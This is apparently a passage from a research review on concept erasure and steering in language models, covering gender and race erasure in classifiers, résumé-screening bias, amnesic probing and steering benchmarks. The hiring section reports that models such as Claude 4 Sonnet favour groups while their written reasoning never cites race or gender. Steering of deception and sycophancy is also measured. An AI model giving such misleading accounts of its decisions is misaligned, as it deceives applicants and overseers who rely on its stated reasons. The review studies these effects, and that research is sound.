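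In experiments on BERT vectors of the biographies, researchers trained classifiers to leak gender through their labels, and four to eight labels were enough to recover it completely. Those labels no longer stood for professions. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked far less. Some leakage is unavoidable and harmless, since any accurate guess that someone is a nurse is evidence that the person is a woman. The experiment shows that linear erasure does not protect against a classifier built to exploit the remaining gender information, but it does not show that an ordinary classifier will exploit it.

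### Matching whole distributions

Equal means are a weak condition, and one reply to the objection is to match everything else about the two groups as well. LEOPARD, the method that Saillenfest and Lemberger propose, learns an orthogonal projection after which men's and women's vectors have distributions as similar as possible. It measures the difference with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

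MMD² = average k(woman, woman) + average k(man, man) − 2 × average k(woman, man)

Here k is a kernel that is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The result is positive if women's vectors tend to be nearer to each other than to men's. With the kernel that Saillenfest and Lemberger chose, the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

LEOPARD alone did not remove strong linear signals well, so the better version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. When BERT's 768-dimensional vectors were reduced to 50 dimensions, a nonlinear probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 54.1%. Always guessing the more common gender would give 53.5%.

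The cost is high. The table gives results for nonlinear profession classifiers that Saillenfest and Lemberger trained on the edited vectors.

| Dimensions kept | Profession accuracy | Overall gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 79.5% | 0.156 | 0.84 |
| 350 | 72.7% | 0.104 | 0.27 |
| 250 | 70.1% | 0.106 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.01 |

Keeping 350 dimensions cut the gap between men and women by a third and lowered accuracy by about seven points. Cutting the gap by almost half lowered accuracy by 25 points. At 50 dimensions, differences between men and women remained, but they had almost no correlation with the gender make-up of the profession.

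Better optimisation can't recover all of the lost accuracy. If men's and women's vectors had identical distributions, any classifier would label the same share of each group as nurses. In the earlier example, where half the women and a tenth of the men are nurses, it would mislabel at least 20% of people in a dataset with equal numbers of men and women.

Erasure should therefore reduce accuracy less when the concept and the task have little to do with each other. Saillenfest and Lemberger's other fairness test is consistent with this. It used equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, and equal numbers in African-American and Standard American English. An earlier nonlinear method, KRaM, reduced the gap between the two kinds of English from 0.150 to 0.066 and lost about two points of accuracy. LEOPARD lost four points to reach a similar gap, because it had to discard so many dimensions.

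### Edits that stay near real activations

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tried to avoid such losses by changing each activation separately. They start from the hypothesis that real activations occupy a thin, curved region of the space, which they call a manifold, and that edits within this region do less damage than edits that leave it. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict gender from the activations. For each activation, find the direction that changes the prediction fastest.
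2. Look up the nearest unedited activations and find the directions in which they mostly vary. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies along these.
3. Reduce the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by no more than a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes two directions along which one group varies more than the other. The second step targets gender information that can remain even when the two groups have equal means, such as when women's values lie at both extremes and men's lie in the middle.

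Of the study's 119 settings, 80 concern facial attributes in pictures, and the other 39 combine 13 language models with three concepts: gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the safety of an answer. For gender, Avitan and colleagues used the biographies again. After LEACE, a nonlinear probe still identified gender with 74.3% accuracy on average. MANCE++ reduced this to 53.9%, no better than always guessing the more common gender, and lowered profession accuracy by only 1.4 points on average.

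The results depended on how much profession accuracy the method was allowed to lose. MANCE++ brought the probe down to chance in 3 of the 13 models when the limit was one percentage point, and in 12 when it was five. Staying near real activations seems to matter. Without that restriction, but with the rest of the method unchanged, the probe remained 6 to 10 points above chance across the language settings, compared with at most 1.6 points for MANCE++.

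These are large improvements over LEACE, but the chance-level results are for one fairly weak probe. The network that tests for gender has 128 hidden units, while the one that guides the erasure has 512. On Gemma-3 12B, the test network scored 53.9% after LEACE alone and 60.6% after the additional projection in MANCE++. A projection can't add information about gender, so the network must have missed some the first time. Avitan and colleagues also picked the best round of editing by its results on the test data, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee that gender is unrecoverable.

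They didn't report a true-positive-rate gap either. So far the evidence shows only that MANCE++ hides gender better, though it may well make profession predictions fairer too.

### Protecting the profession signal

SPLICE, the variant of LEACE that preserves the signal for a chosen task, addresses the lost accuracy instead of the leakage. Holstege and colleagues tested it on classifying whether the subject of a biography was a professor. They built training sets with increasingly strong correlations between being a professor and being a man, then tested on biographies where the two were unrelated. As the correlation grew, SPLICE outperformed LEACE by a wider margin, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

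This advantage depends on regularization. Without it, SPLICE and LEACE would give the same predictions. The case for SPLICE is stronger in a language model whose last layer stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Some profession words, like "plumber", suggest a gender only by stereotype, while others, like "waitress", state it. A good edit would remove the influence of the stereotype but keep the influence of a stated gender.

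They estimated how much a one-point rise in the stereotype score or the factual score multiplied the odds of "he", where 1 means no influence. In Llama 2 7B, the figure for stereotypes fell from 3.59 to 0.85 with LEACE and 0.79 with SPLICE, both slightly below 1. The figure for facts fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, the figure for facts fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and 13.43 with SPLICE. SPLICE retained more factual gender than LEACE in both models, but it also changed how much the models relied on it.

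SPLICE needs a label for whatever it is meant to protect, and it does not address nonlinear leakage. Holstege and colleagues found that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, and they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

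## Removing race and gender from hiring decisions by language models

The biography experiments used small classifiers trained on fixed vectors. A chatbot that screens job applicants has no separate classifier to retrain. It takes an instruction and a résumé and answers "Yes" or "No", so an edit has to remove race or gender from its activations without impairing how it processes everything else. Karvonen and Marks tested whether affine concept editing could do this, after finding that simply telling the model not to discriminate fails under realistic conditions.

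### Bias that comes back with realistic details

Economists measure hiring discrimination by sending employers pairs of fictitious résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks ran a similar test on language models. They gave a model each of 111 real résumés from the information technology sector several times, changing only the name and pronouns, for example from "Todd Baker (He/him)" to "Tamika Williams (She/her)". They measured bias as the difference between two groups in the share of candidates the model would interview.

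Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another warned against discriminating either for or against historically disadvantaged groups, a third asked the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest set out several paragraphs of fairness principles. Karvonen and Marks report results averaged over all four.

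With a bare prompt, the instructions kept the gaps below two percentage points in the four open models tested. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11, even though the same instructions were still in the prompt. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three for a short explanation before the answer removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the average gaps reached 12 points.

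The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's page made little difference. Text from General Motors and Palantir had a similar effect to Meta's.

The models' written reasoning didn't reveal this bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and changing the demographic signal flipped its decision on 63 résumés. Its reasoning didn't mention race or gender as a factor in any of those decisions. It accepted one résumé with a long military career under the name Tamika Williams, writing that her skills would transfer to a private company, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, giving as one reason that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

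Some models mention race more often in their reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for hidden biases on the same collection of résumés. A language model proposed attributes that might matter and produced pairs of résumés that differed in each. The search flagged an attribute if changing it altered the screening model's decisions but the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Five of the seven models had an unstated preference for women, and five had one for Black-sounding names. These preferences were mostly 3 to 5 points. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so checking the reasoning might catch bias in only some models.

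A gap of 12 points is also much larger than is typical. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of résumés each. The résumés were matched to real job postings, and the prompts included no instruction to avoid bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points, slightly more than human recruiters had in a large field experiment. Every later model either favoured Black-sounding names, by 3 points at most, or had no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

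The bias doesn't always run in the same direction, either. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open models to rate how well a job suited a candidate whose profile explicitly stated their race or gender. Adverts full of words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the ratings for women, and adverts that asked for "seamless cultural fit" lowered them for candidates who weren't White. This task differs from screening résumés, but the results matter for the choice of remedy. An edit that pushed every decision towards White men would reduce the bias on Karvonen and Marks's prompts but increase it on these. Moving everyone to the midpoint doesn't require knowing in advance which group the model will favour.

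### The edit, step by step

Karvonen and Marks estimated the race and gender directions from an existing set of 116 short synthetic scenarios, such as decisions about jobs and credit. Each scenario comes in versions that are identical except for the demographics of the person described. For each attribute and each layer, the procedure is:

1. Average the activations over all tokens for each group of texts, and take the difference in means, rescaled by the standard deviations, as the direction u.
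2. Find the midpoint b between the two groups along u.
3. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint for both attributes:

v′ = v − (u_race·v − b_race)u_race − (u_gender·v − b_gender)u_gender

The last step applies to every token at every layer. If the two directions aren't at right angles, each correction slightly disturbs the other, so the activation ends up close to both midpoints but not exactly at either.

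The synthetic scenarios differ only in demographics, so the directions estimated from them should capture little else. This is an advantage over the biographies, in which gender is correlated with profession.

The edit reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points in every realistic setting, and usually to less than 1. The directions came from short invented scenarios and no résumés, but they still worked on long real documents. The edit worked even on the Gemma-3 models, which simple zeroing had broken.

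In a harder test, Karvonen and Marks used résumés without names and added a line saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured graduates of the historically Black colleges, and the edit also removed most of this gap.

A college also indicates prestige and region, so the preference might not have been about race. The researchers' best evidence that race was involved is that the preference shrank when they used a race direction learned from other texts. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because names also hint at social class, and the direction may partly reflect class.

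Employers may not need erasure if they can delete the applicant's name. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when scoring Japanese résumés. Instructing the models to ignore gender failed in all five, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. When only the name reveals gender, removing it is easier than editing activations and also works on commercial models. Erasure is more useful when something a recruiter has a reason to read, such as a degree, reveals gender.

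### What the edit costs

To check for side effects, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. They also recorded the share of all candidates that each model would interview.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
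| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The interview rates come from the realistic setting. With bare prompts, which produced little bias to correct, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

The loss of general knowledge was between 0.10 and 3.71 points, and was negligible for Mistral and Gemma-2. The changes in interview rates are more worrying. Karvonen and Marks say the changes in the realistic setting mainly reflect the correction of bias, but this can't account for Gemma-3 12B. If a model's interview rate is 12 points lower for White candidates than for Black candidates, and an edit closes the gap by raising only the rate for White candidates, the overall rate rises by 6 points when the groups are the same size. Gemma-3 12B's overall rate rose by 13.5 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient towards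 everyone, and an employer using it would hold a quarter more interviews.

Neither measure shows whether an edited model still picks the better candidates. Equal interview rates can't show that either, because a model that rejects everyone also has equal rates. In an earlier attempt at erasure, the edited model rejected everyone.

### An earlier edit that did not carry over

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) edited race out of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are much smaller than the models Karvonen and Marks used two months later. They invented applicants for jobs and universities, each with a few qualifications and a name suggesting they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma accepted 69.5% of White job applicants and 62.0% of Black ones.

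The researchers measured bias by giving the model the same qualifications under names from each of the four groups. They took the standard deviation of its four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged this over all the profiles and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if the name never changes the decision and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. Asking Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in hiring from 8.55 to 20.34, and telling it that fairness was "very important" made it reject everyone.

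Nguyen and Tan looked for race with distributed alignment search, a method that trains on the model's decisions instead of comparing average activations. Take a target applicant t and a source applicant s with a different name. The method replaces one part of the target's activation with the same part of the source's:

h(t)′ = P⊥h(t) + Ph(s)

P projects onto a candidate subspace (a set of directions) and P⊥ onto everything at right angles to it. If the subspace encodes only race, the swap should produce the decision the model would have made if t had s's name. The search adjusts the subspace to make this happen as often as possible. For Gemma, the best subspace used 500 of the 2,048 dimensions and produced that decision up to 85% of the time.

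They then compared two ways of erasing race. Replacing the component in the subspace with its average over all applicants reduced Gemma's bias by 57% in university admissions and 38% in hiring. Projecting the subspace out reduced it by 81% in admissions, but in hiring Gemma rejected every applicant. Projecting out 500 random dimensions had the same result, so the damage probably came from deleting a quarter of the dimensions rather than from erasing race.

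The averaging edit transferred from admissions to hiring, where it reduced bias by 63%. It failed when the applicant's details came as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, and Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the *whole* activation did almost as well, so we can learn little about the race subspace from this result. Llama's results were weaker, with no successful reduction of bias in hiring.

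Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and chose synthetic data partly to test whether their own directions would generalise better. Their directions did generalise better, but the two studies differ in too many ways to pin down the reason. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, removed one direction per attribute, and edited every token at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer. The most plausible explanation is the size of Nguyen and Tan's subspace and how they found it. A search for a 500-dimensional subspace, trained on applicants described in one format, can easily pick up features of that format along with race. Preventing linear predictors from detecting race requires far fewer dimensions, since the means of four groups can differ along at most three directions.

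### Where the preference comes from

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* that most of the bias comes after pre-training. They tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations, stating each candidate's demographics explicitly. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

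The study included ten pairs of a base model and its post-trained version. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. Some of this growth is a by-product of learning the task, since the base models also barely responded to qualifications, and post-training increased the effects of skill and experience by 235 to 352%. But the effects of gender and race grew more, by around 400%.

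Wang, Shen and Thaler also studied the internals of Olmo-3-32B, a model with public training data. They measured how far its representation of each attribute pushed the decision towards hiring at each layer, before and after post-training. Post-training changed little in the early layers. In the deeper layers, it shifted this effect in favour of women and Black candidates and, by the last layer, slightly against disabled candidates. The safety examples used in post-training contained 34% less material supporting equality for disabled people than for women, and 40% less than for racial groups. The researchers suspect that this imbalance explains the difference, but they didn't test this by retraining a model on more balanced data.

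An applicant's race might affect a hiring decision through the model's estimate of competence, among other routes. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed a difference in means between sentences from experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and sentences from novices, and used it as a steering vector on résumés adapted from Karvonen and Marks. Steering activations towards "novice" lowered Gemma-2 9B's hiring rate from 78.4% to 52.7%, and Llama-3 8B's from 95.3% to 41.2%.

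In a separate experiment, models answered professional questions from users who mentioned their gender, race or income. These details shifted the activations along the expertise direction even when the reading level of the answer stayed the same. Income also affected the answers themselves. The evidence for race and gender is weaker, because the paper's text describes differences between groups but one of its captions reports no significant ones. If the finding holds up, it would help explain how models that pass a simple bias test can fail with a different prompt. It would also be a reason to edit a model before anyone has seen it discriminate.

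### Which differences should a model ignore?

Karvonen and Marks edited only race and gender, and treated each as having two values. They acknowledge that this leaves out other racial groups, non-binary people, age, pregnancy and disability, and suggest that later work could remove whole subspaces instead of single directions. Gao and colleagues recount that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a maker of recruitment software, must face claims that its screening discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The edit does not address age discrimination of the kind alleged against Workday, or the disability penalty that Wang, Shen and Thaler found.

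Erasing another attribute requires texts labelled for that attribute, and someone must first suspect that it affects the model's decisions. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues found that the model QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking applicants for a job whose description didn't mention languages, a preference few people would have thought to check for.

Equal interview rates are also only one idea of fairness, and they can hide unequal treatment that cancels out. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It chose the White-sounding name in 953 of these and the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap reflects only the difference between them:

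(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1%

If each group had won 698 times, the gap would have been zero, but switching the name would still have changed the outcome in one in 17 pairs.

US regulators use a different measure, the ratio of selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe, regulators treat a protected group's selection rate below 80% of the majority's as initial evidence of discrimination. Selection rates of 34% and 45% fail this test (the ratio is 0.76), while rates of 74% and 85% pass (0.87), although the gap is 11 points in both cases. The rule also applies to real applicants, whose résumés differ. If one group has less work experience on average, perhaps because of past discrimination, a model that ignores race completely may still select too few of its members. The edit by Karvonen and Marks can't fix this, because its directions come from texts that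 differ only in demographics.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that some decisions should take group differences into account. A synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates. A shop that bans headwear can reject an applicant for wearing a baseball cap, but US law requires it to make reasonable allowance for a hijab. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault, so a model could pass those 32 by ignoring group membership.

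One study tested models on 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them alike. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B were almost perfect on two popular older benchmarks but seldom scored above 0.75 on the study's new measures, where guessing scores 0.33. Anti-bias instructions nearly always made models worse at recognising differences that matter. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would, when given these instructions, say that neither sex was.

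These experiments used instructions rather than erasure, but an edit that holds race and gender at the midpoint for every token could plausibly do similar damage, and the MMLU scores don't rule this out.

A model can be more biased when it is less likely to recognise race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested how Llama 3 models matched the words "black" and "white" with other words. The post-trained 70B model rarely agreed with openly racist statements. But it paired "black" with guilt, weapons and negative words 91.4% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the base model. Post-training had also made a smaller version more likely to treat "black" as a colour rather than a race. When the researchers replaced that model's activations for the two words with activations from an explicitly racial context, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They suspect that a model has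 to recognise race before its safety training takes effect.

This is a reason not to assume that erasure always helps, though it probably has limited relevance to résumés. Hiring tests usually signal race through racially distinctive names. When Sun and colleagues used such names in place of the ambiguous words, the post-trained model's biased pairings fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance.

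Karvonen and Marks say they want to neutralise the influence of race and gender on particular decisions, without necessarily erasing everything a model knows about either. Because their edit acts only while the model is running, an employer could switch it on for screening and off for a question about religious dress. This works when the two tasks are separate, but it would work less well for disability, where US law calls for reasonable accommodation as well as equal treatment. If an illness caused a two-year gap in an applicant's employment, a fair screener needs to know about the illness to judge the gap.

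## What erasure shows about a model and how well it steers one

Karvonen and Marks could show that race affected models' hiring decisions by changing the name on a résumé, without looking inside the models. Many concepts can't be changed separately in the text. Nobody can rewrite a sentence so that "ran" stops being a verb and everything else stays the same. Researchers can instead test whether a model uses such a concept by erasing it from the activations and seeing whether the model gets worse at its task.

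### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a procedure and used it to test whether BERT relies on grammar when it fills in missing words. A probe can't answer this question, because a probe for part of speech (noun, verb and so on) may be detecting how common a word is instead (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

Amnesic probing has five steps:

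1. Train a linear probe to check that the property can be read from BERT's activations.
2. Erase the property. Elazar and colleagues used INLP, which projects out one classifier's directions after another.
3. Let BERT predict words from the edited activations, and measure how much its accuracy falls.
4. Repeat the test after removing the same number of *random* directions. Almost any edit does some damage, so only a larger fall than this one counts as evidence.
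5. Attach the correct labels to the edited activations and retrain the output layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the edit removed something besides the property.

BERT correctly predicted 94.1% of words when they were visible in its input. Erasing 12 coarse parts of speech from its last layer cut this to 61.9%, while random erasure cut it only to 89.7%. So BERT was apparently using part of speech, or something closely tied to it.

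A probe of BERT's last layer was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. But erasing this information slightly raised BERT's accuracy at predicting words, so the predictions didn't depend on it. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy showed no detectable relationship to the effect of erasure, although only a strong relationship would have been detectable with six data points.

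BERT's specific mistakes are better evidence than the overall fall in accuracy. In a harder version of the test, which hid the word to be predicted, erasing part of speech lowered accuracy by 66 points on determiners such as "the" but only 9 on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect mistakes like these from a model that had lost information about parts of speech.

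### How a blunt edit overstates a concept's importance

The experiment's weakness is that INLP removes far more than it needs to. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests with methods that remove less. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each edit; before editing, it was 94.1%.

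| Property erased | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech (12 labels) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech (45 labels) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical relation (41 labels) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Erasing coarse part of speech with INLP lowered accuracy by 21 points (32 in the original study), compared with about 4 points with LEACE.

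In the other two rows, random erasure did more harm than INLP, so by the rules of amnesic probing those INLP results don't show whether BERT uses either property. Random erasure did so much harm because it removed as many directions as INLP did, 765 for fine part of speech and 779 for grammatical relations. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so this left three dimensions in the first case and none in the second.

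LEACE did more harm than its random control in all three tests, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got similar results by projecting out differences in means. But when the edit is small, it can easily do more harm than the control, because the control matches the number of directions removed but not the amount of disturbance. Twelve random directions out of 768 account for, on average, 1.6% of the variation in BERT's activations, and the directions that separate nouns from verbs probably account for much more.

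An edit that removes more than it needs to can also mislead researchers about where a model uses a concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues used INLP and LEACE to erase part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, nearly half the total, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

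Elazar and colleagues had also found the peak at layer 11 when BERT could see the word, even though they used INLP. Their result may match LEACE's because they subtracted the damage that random erasure caused at each layer. When the word was hidden, they found the peak at layer 3, so the location depends on the task as well as the method.

### Erasing a concept from every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer may have little effect even if the concept is important, because later layers may rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

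Concept scrubbing deals with this by applying LEACE to each layer in turn. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part of speech from two families of text-generating models, LLaMA and Pythia. They measured the models' loss in bits per byte, where lower means better predictions. They compared LEACE with an older method called SAL, which doesn't account for correlations between coordinates or for a nonzero mean.

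| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 |
| Guessing from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Both methods aim to remove everything that a linear predictor could use to tell the part of speech, so the extra 1.51 bits that SAL adds to LLaMA 7B's loss come mostly from damage to other information. Belrose and colleagues conclude that they would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech if they had used only SAL.

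The last row gives another reason for doubt. A model without any grasp of grammar should still predict better than one that ignores the context. After SAL, LLaMA 7B predicted worse than a model that ignores the context, so the edit had broken it. By the same standard, LEACE broke Pythia 6.9B and two of the other three Pythia models. The LLaMA results are good evidence that those models rely on part of speech, but 1.73 isn't an exact measure of how much. It may include some unrelated damage from the edit, and it leaves out any use the model makes of nonlinear traces. Belrose and colleagues also wanted scrubbing tested on much narrower concepts.

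### Adding, zeroing and setting

Steering uses the same directions to control a model's behaviour rather than to study it. The three common edits are adding a steering vector, setting the component along a direction to zero, and setting that component to a chosen value.

Suppose activations along some direction average 3 in texts without a behaviour and 5 in texts with it. Someone wants to suppress the behaviour on two prompts, one starting at 3 and the other at 5.

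| Edit | Prompt starting at 3 | Prompt starting at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding moves every activation by the same amount, so the result depends on the starting value. Here it corrects the second prompt but pushes the first to an unusual value. The other two edits give the same result from any starting value, but only setting the value to 3 gives both prompts one that is normal for texts without the behaviour.

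Marshall and colleagues call control *standardized* when a given setting produces the same degree of a behaviour whatever the prompt. In their experiments, setting the component gave more standardized control than adding a vector, though the prompt still had some influence. Setting the component also produced coherent text in a recurrent network where zeroing it had produced gibberish. They tested only one behaviour, refusal. Adding a vector may be the better choice for someone who only wants to nudge a model.

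In preliminary tests, LEACE didn't make control more standardized and often made it worse, so the edit that changes activations least doesn't necessarily control behaviour best.

Accounting for the mean and for correlations can still help, particularly when the edit is strong. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B less toxic by subtracting five times the component along a toxicity direction. This did not reduce toxicity, which went from 0.371 to 0.380, and a score for how well the model kept to unrelated concepts, such as mathematics and politeness, fell from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. Their affine method, MidSteer, cut toxicity to 0.281 and left the other score at 8.48.

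MidSteer also changes one concept into another without causing the reverse change. In an image generator, it turned horses into motorcycles and left motorcycles unchanged, whereas reversing the component that separates the two also turned motorcycles into horses.

### Which behaviours respond, and what it costs

Some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, added steering vectors for 50 behaviours to Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results with those from asking the model to behave that way. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

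| Type of behaviour | Steering | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the facts needed to impersonate someone. This is plausible for Marie Curie but fits stock characters such as pirates less well, because stock characters reached higher peak scores than personality traits did when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength.

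As steering got stronger, the target behaviour typically increased, peaked and then declined, while the answers steadily became less coherent and less relevant to the question. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. The steering average seems to include very strong settings that nobody would choose in practice, so it probably exaggerates how much careful steering reduces relevance. The distance between the positive and negative examples didn't predict how well a vector would work (the correlation was −0.05), so there was no obvious way to pick good vectors without testing them.

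Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured the side effects of steering at more carefully chosen settings. The study covered four models of seven or eight billion parameters and seven behaviours, each steered up and down, for a total of 56 cases. For each case, Raj looked for the most effective steering strength that kept losses on three general ability tests within a fixed limit, then tested that setting on new questions.

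| Permitted loss on any test | Cases with a usable setting | Settings that still worked and stayed within budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Most of the settings that failed under the strictest budget failed because the model lost too much ability. The behaviour still changed in 23 of the 24 settings. Raj counted a setting as a success only if the data could rule out, with some confidence, a loss larger than the budget allowed, so a few of these failures may be due to small samples.

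Steering had reliable but modest effects on behaviour. On average, it shifted the probability of the target answer by about 12 percentage points, and the shift was nearly the same on new questions as on those used to choose the setting.

Even when steering stayed within the three-point budget, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, although the test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Multiple-choice results carried over unevenly to free text. Steering could make written answers more or less sycophantic, as intended, but attempts to increase or reduce hallucination (making things up) both slightly increased it.

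### What a successful edit proves

Probing and steering can give different results. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that linear probes could detect hallucination in several kinds of model, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends testing a direction with both probing and steering, because passing both is a stricter test than passing either one alone.

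Successful steering shows that the direction matters. In Raj's study, random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the target behaviour, and neither did vectors computed from the same examples with the labels shuffled. Raj also scaled random vectors until they disturbed the model's answers on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did, the kind of control that the part-of-speech experiments lacked. The scaled vectors didn't reproduce the effect, so general disruption can't explain it.

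What the direction *means* is harder to establish. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors have the same effect. For a small steering vector v, the change in the model's output is roughly Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of the activation. If the output is insensitive to some vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

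J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

For example, if later layers respond only to the first of two coordinates, adding (2, 0) and adding (2, 7) produce the same behaviour, though the vectors point in very different directions. Behaviour alone therefore can't show which vector corresponds to the concept.

The experiments behind this argument are weaker than the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors of length 1 to their steering vectors and saw little change, but a vector of that length may be tiny beside the steering vector. They also compared two ways of computing a vector from the same examples. In one case the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, yet the model's outputs scored about the same, which could mean either that both vectors worked or that neither had much effect.

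Erasure has less of this ambiguity, because adding v₀ to the direction changes which component the edit removes. The labelled texts also determine the direction, which is the difference between the two groups' means, though the direction may still reflect other differences between the groups. Steering along one direction can also affect several concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Steering a feature changed the intended concept but also shifted others that should have been independent of it.

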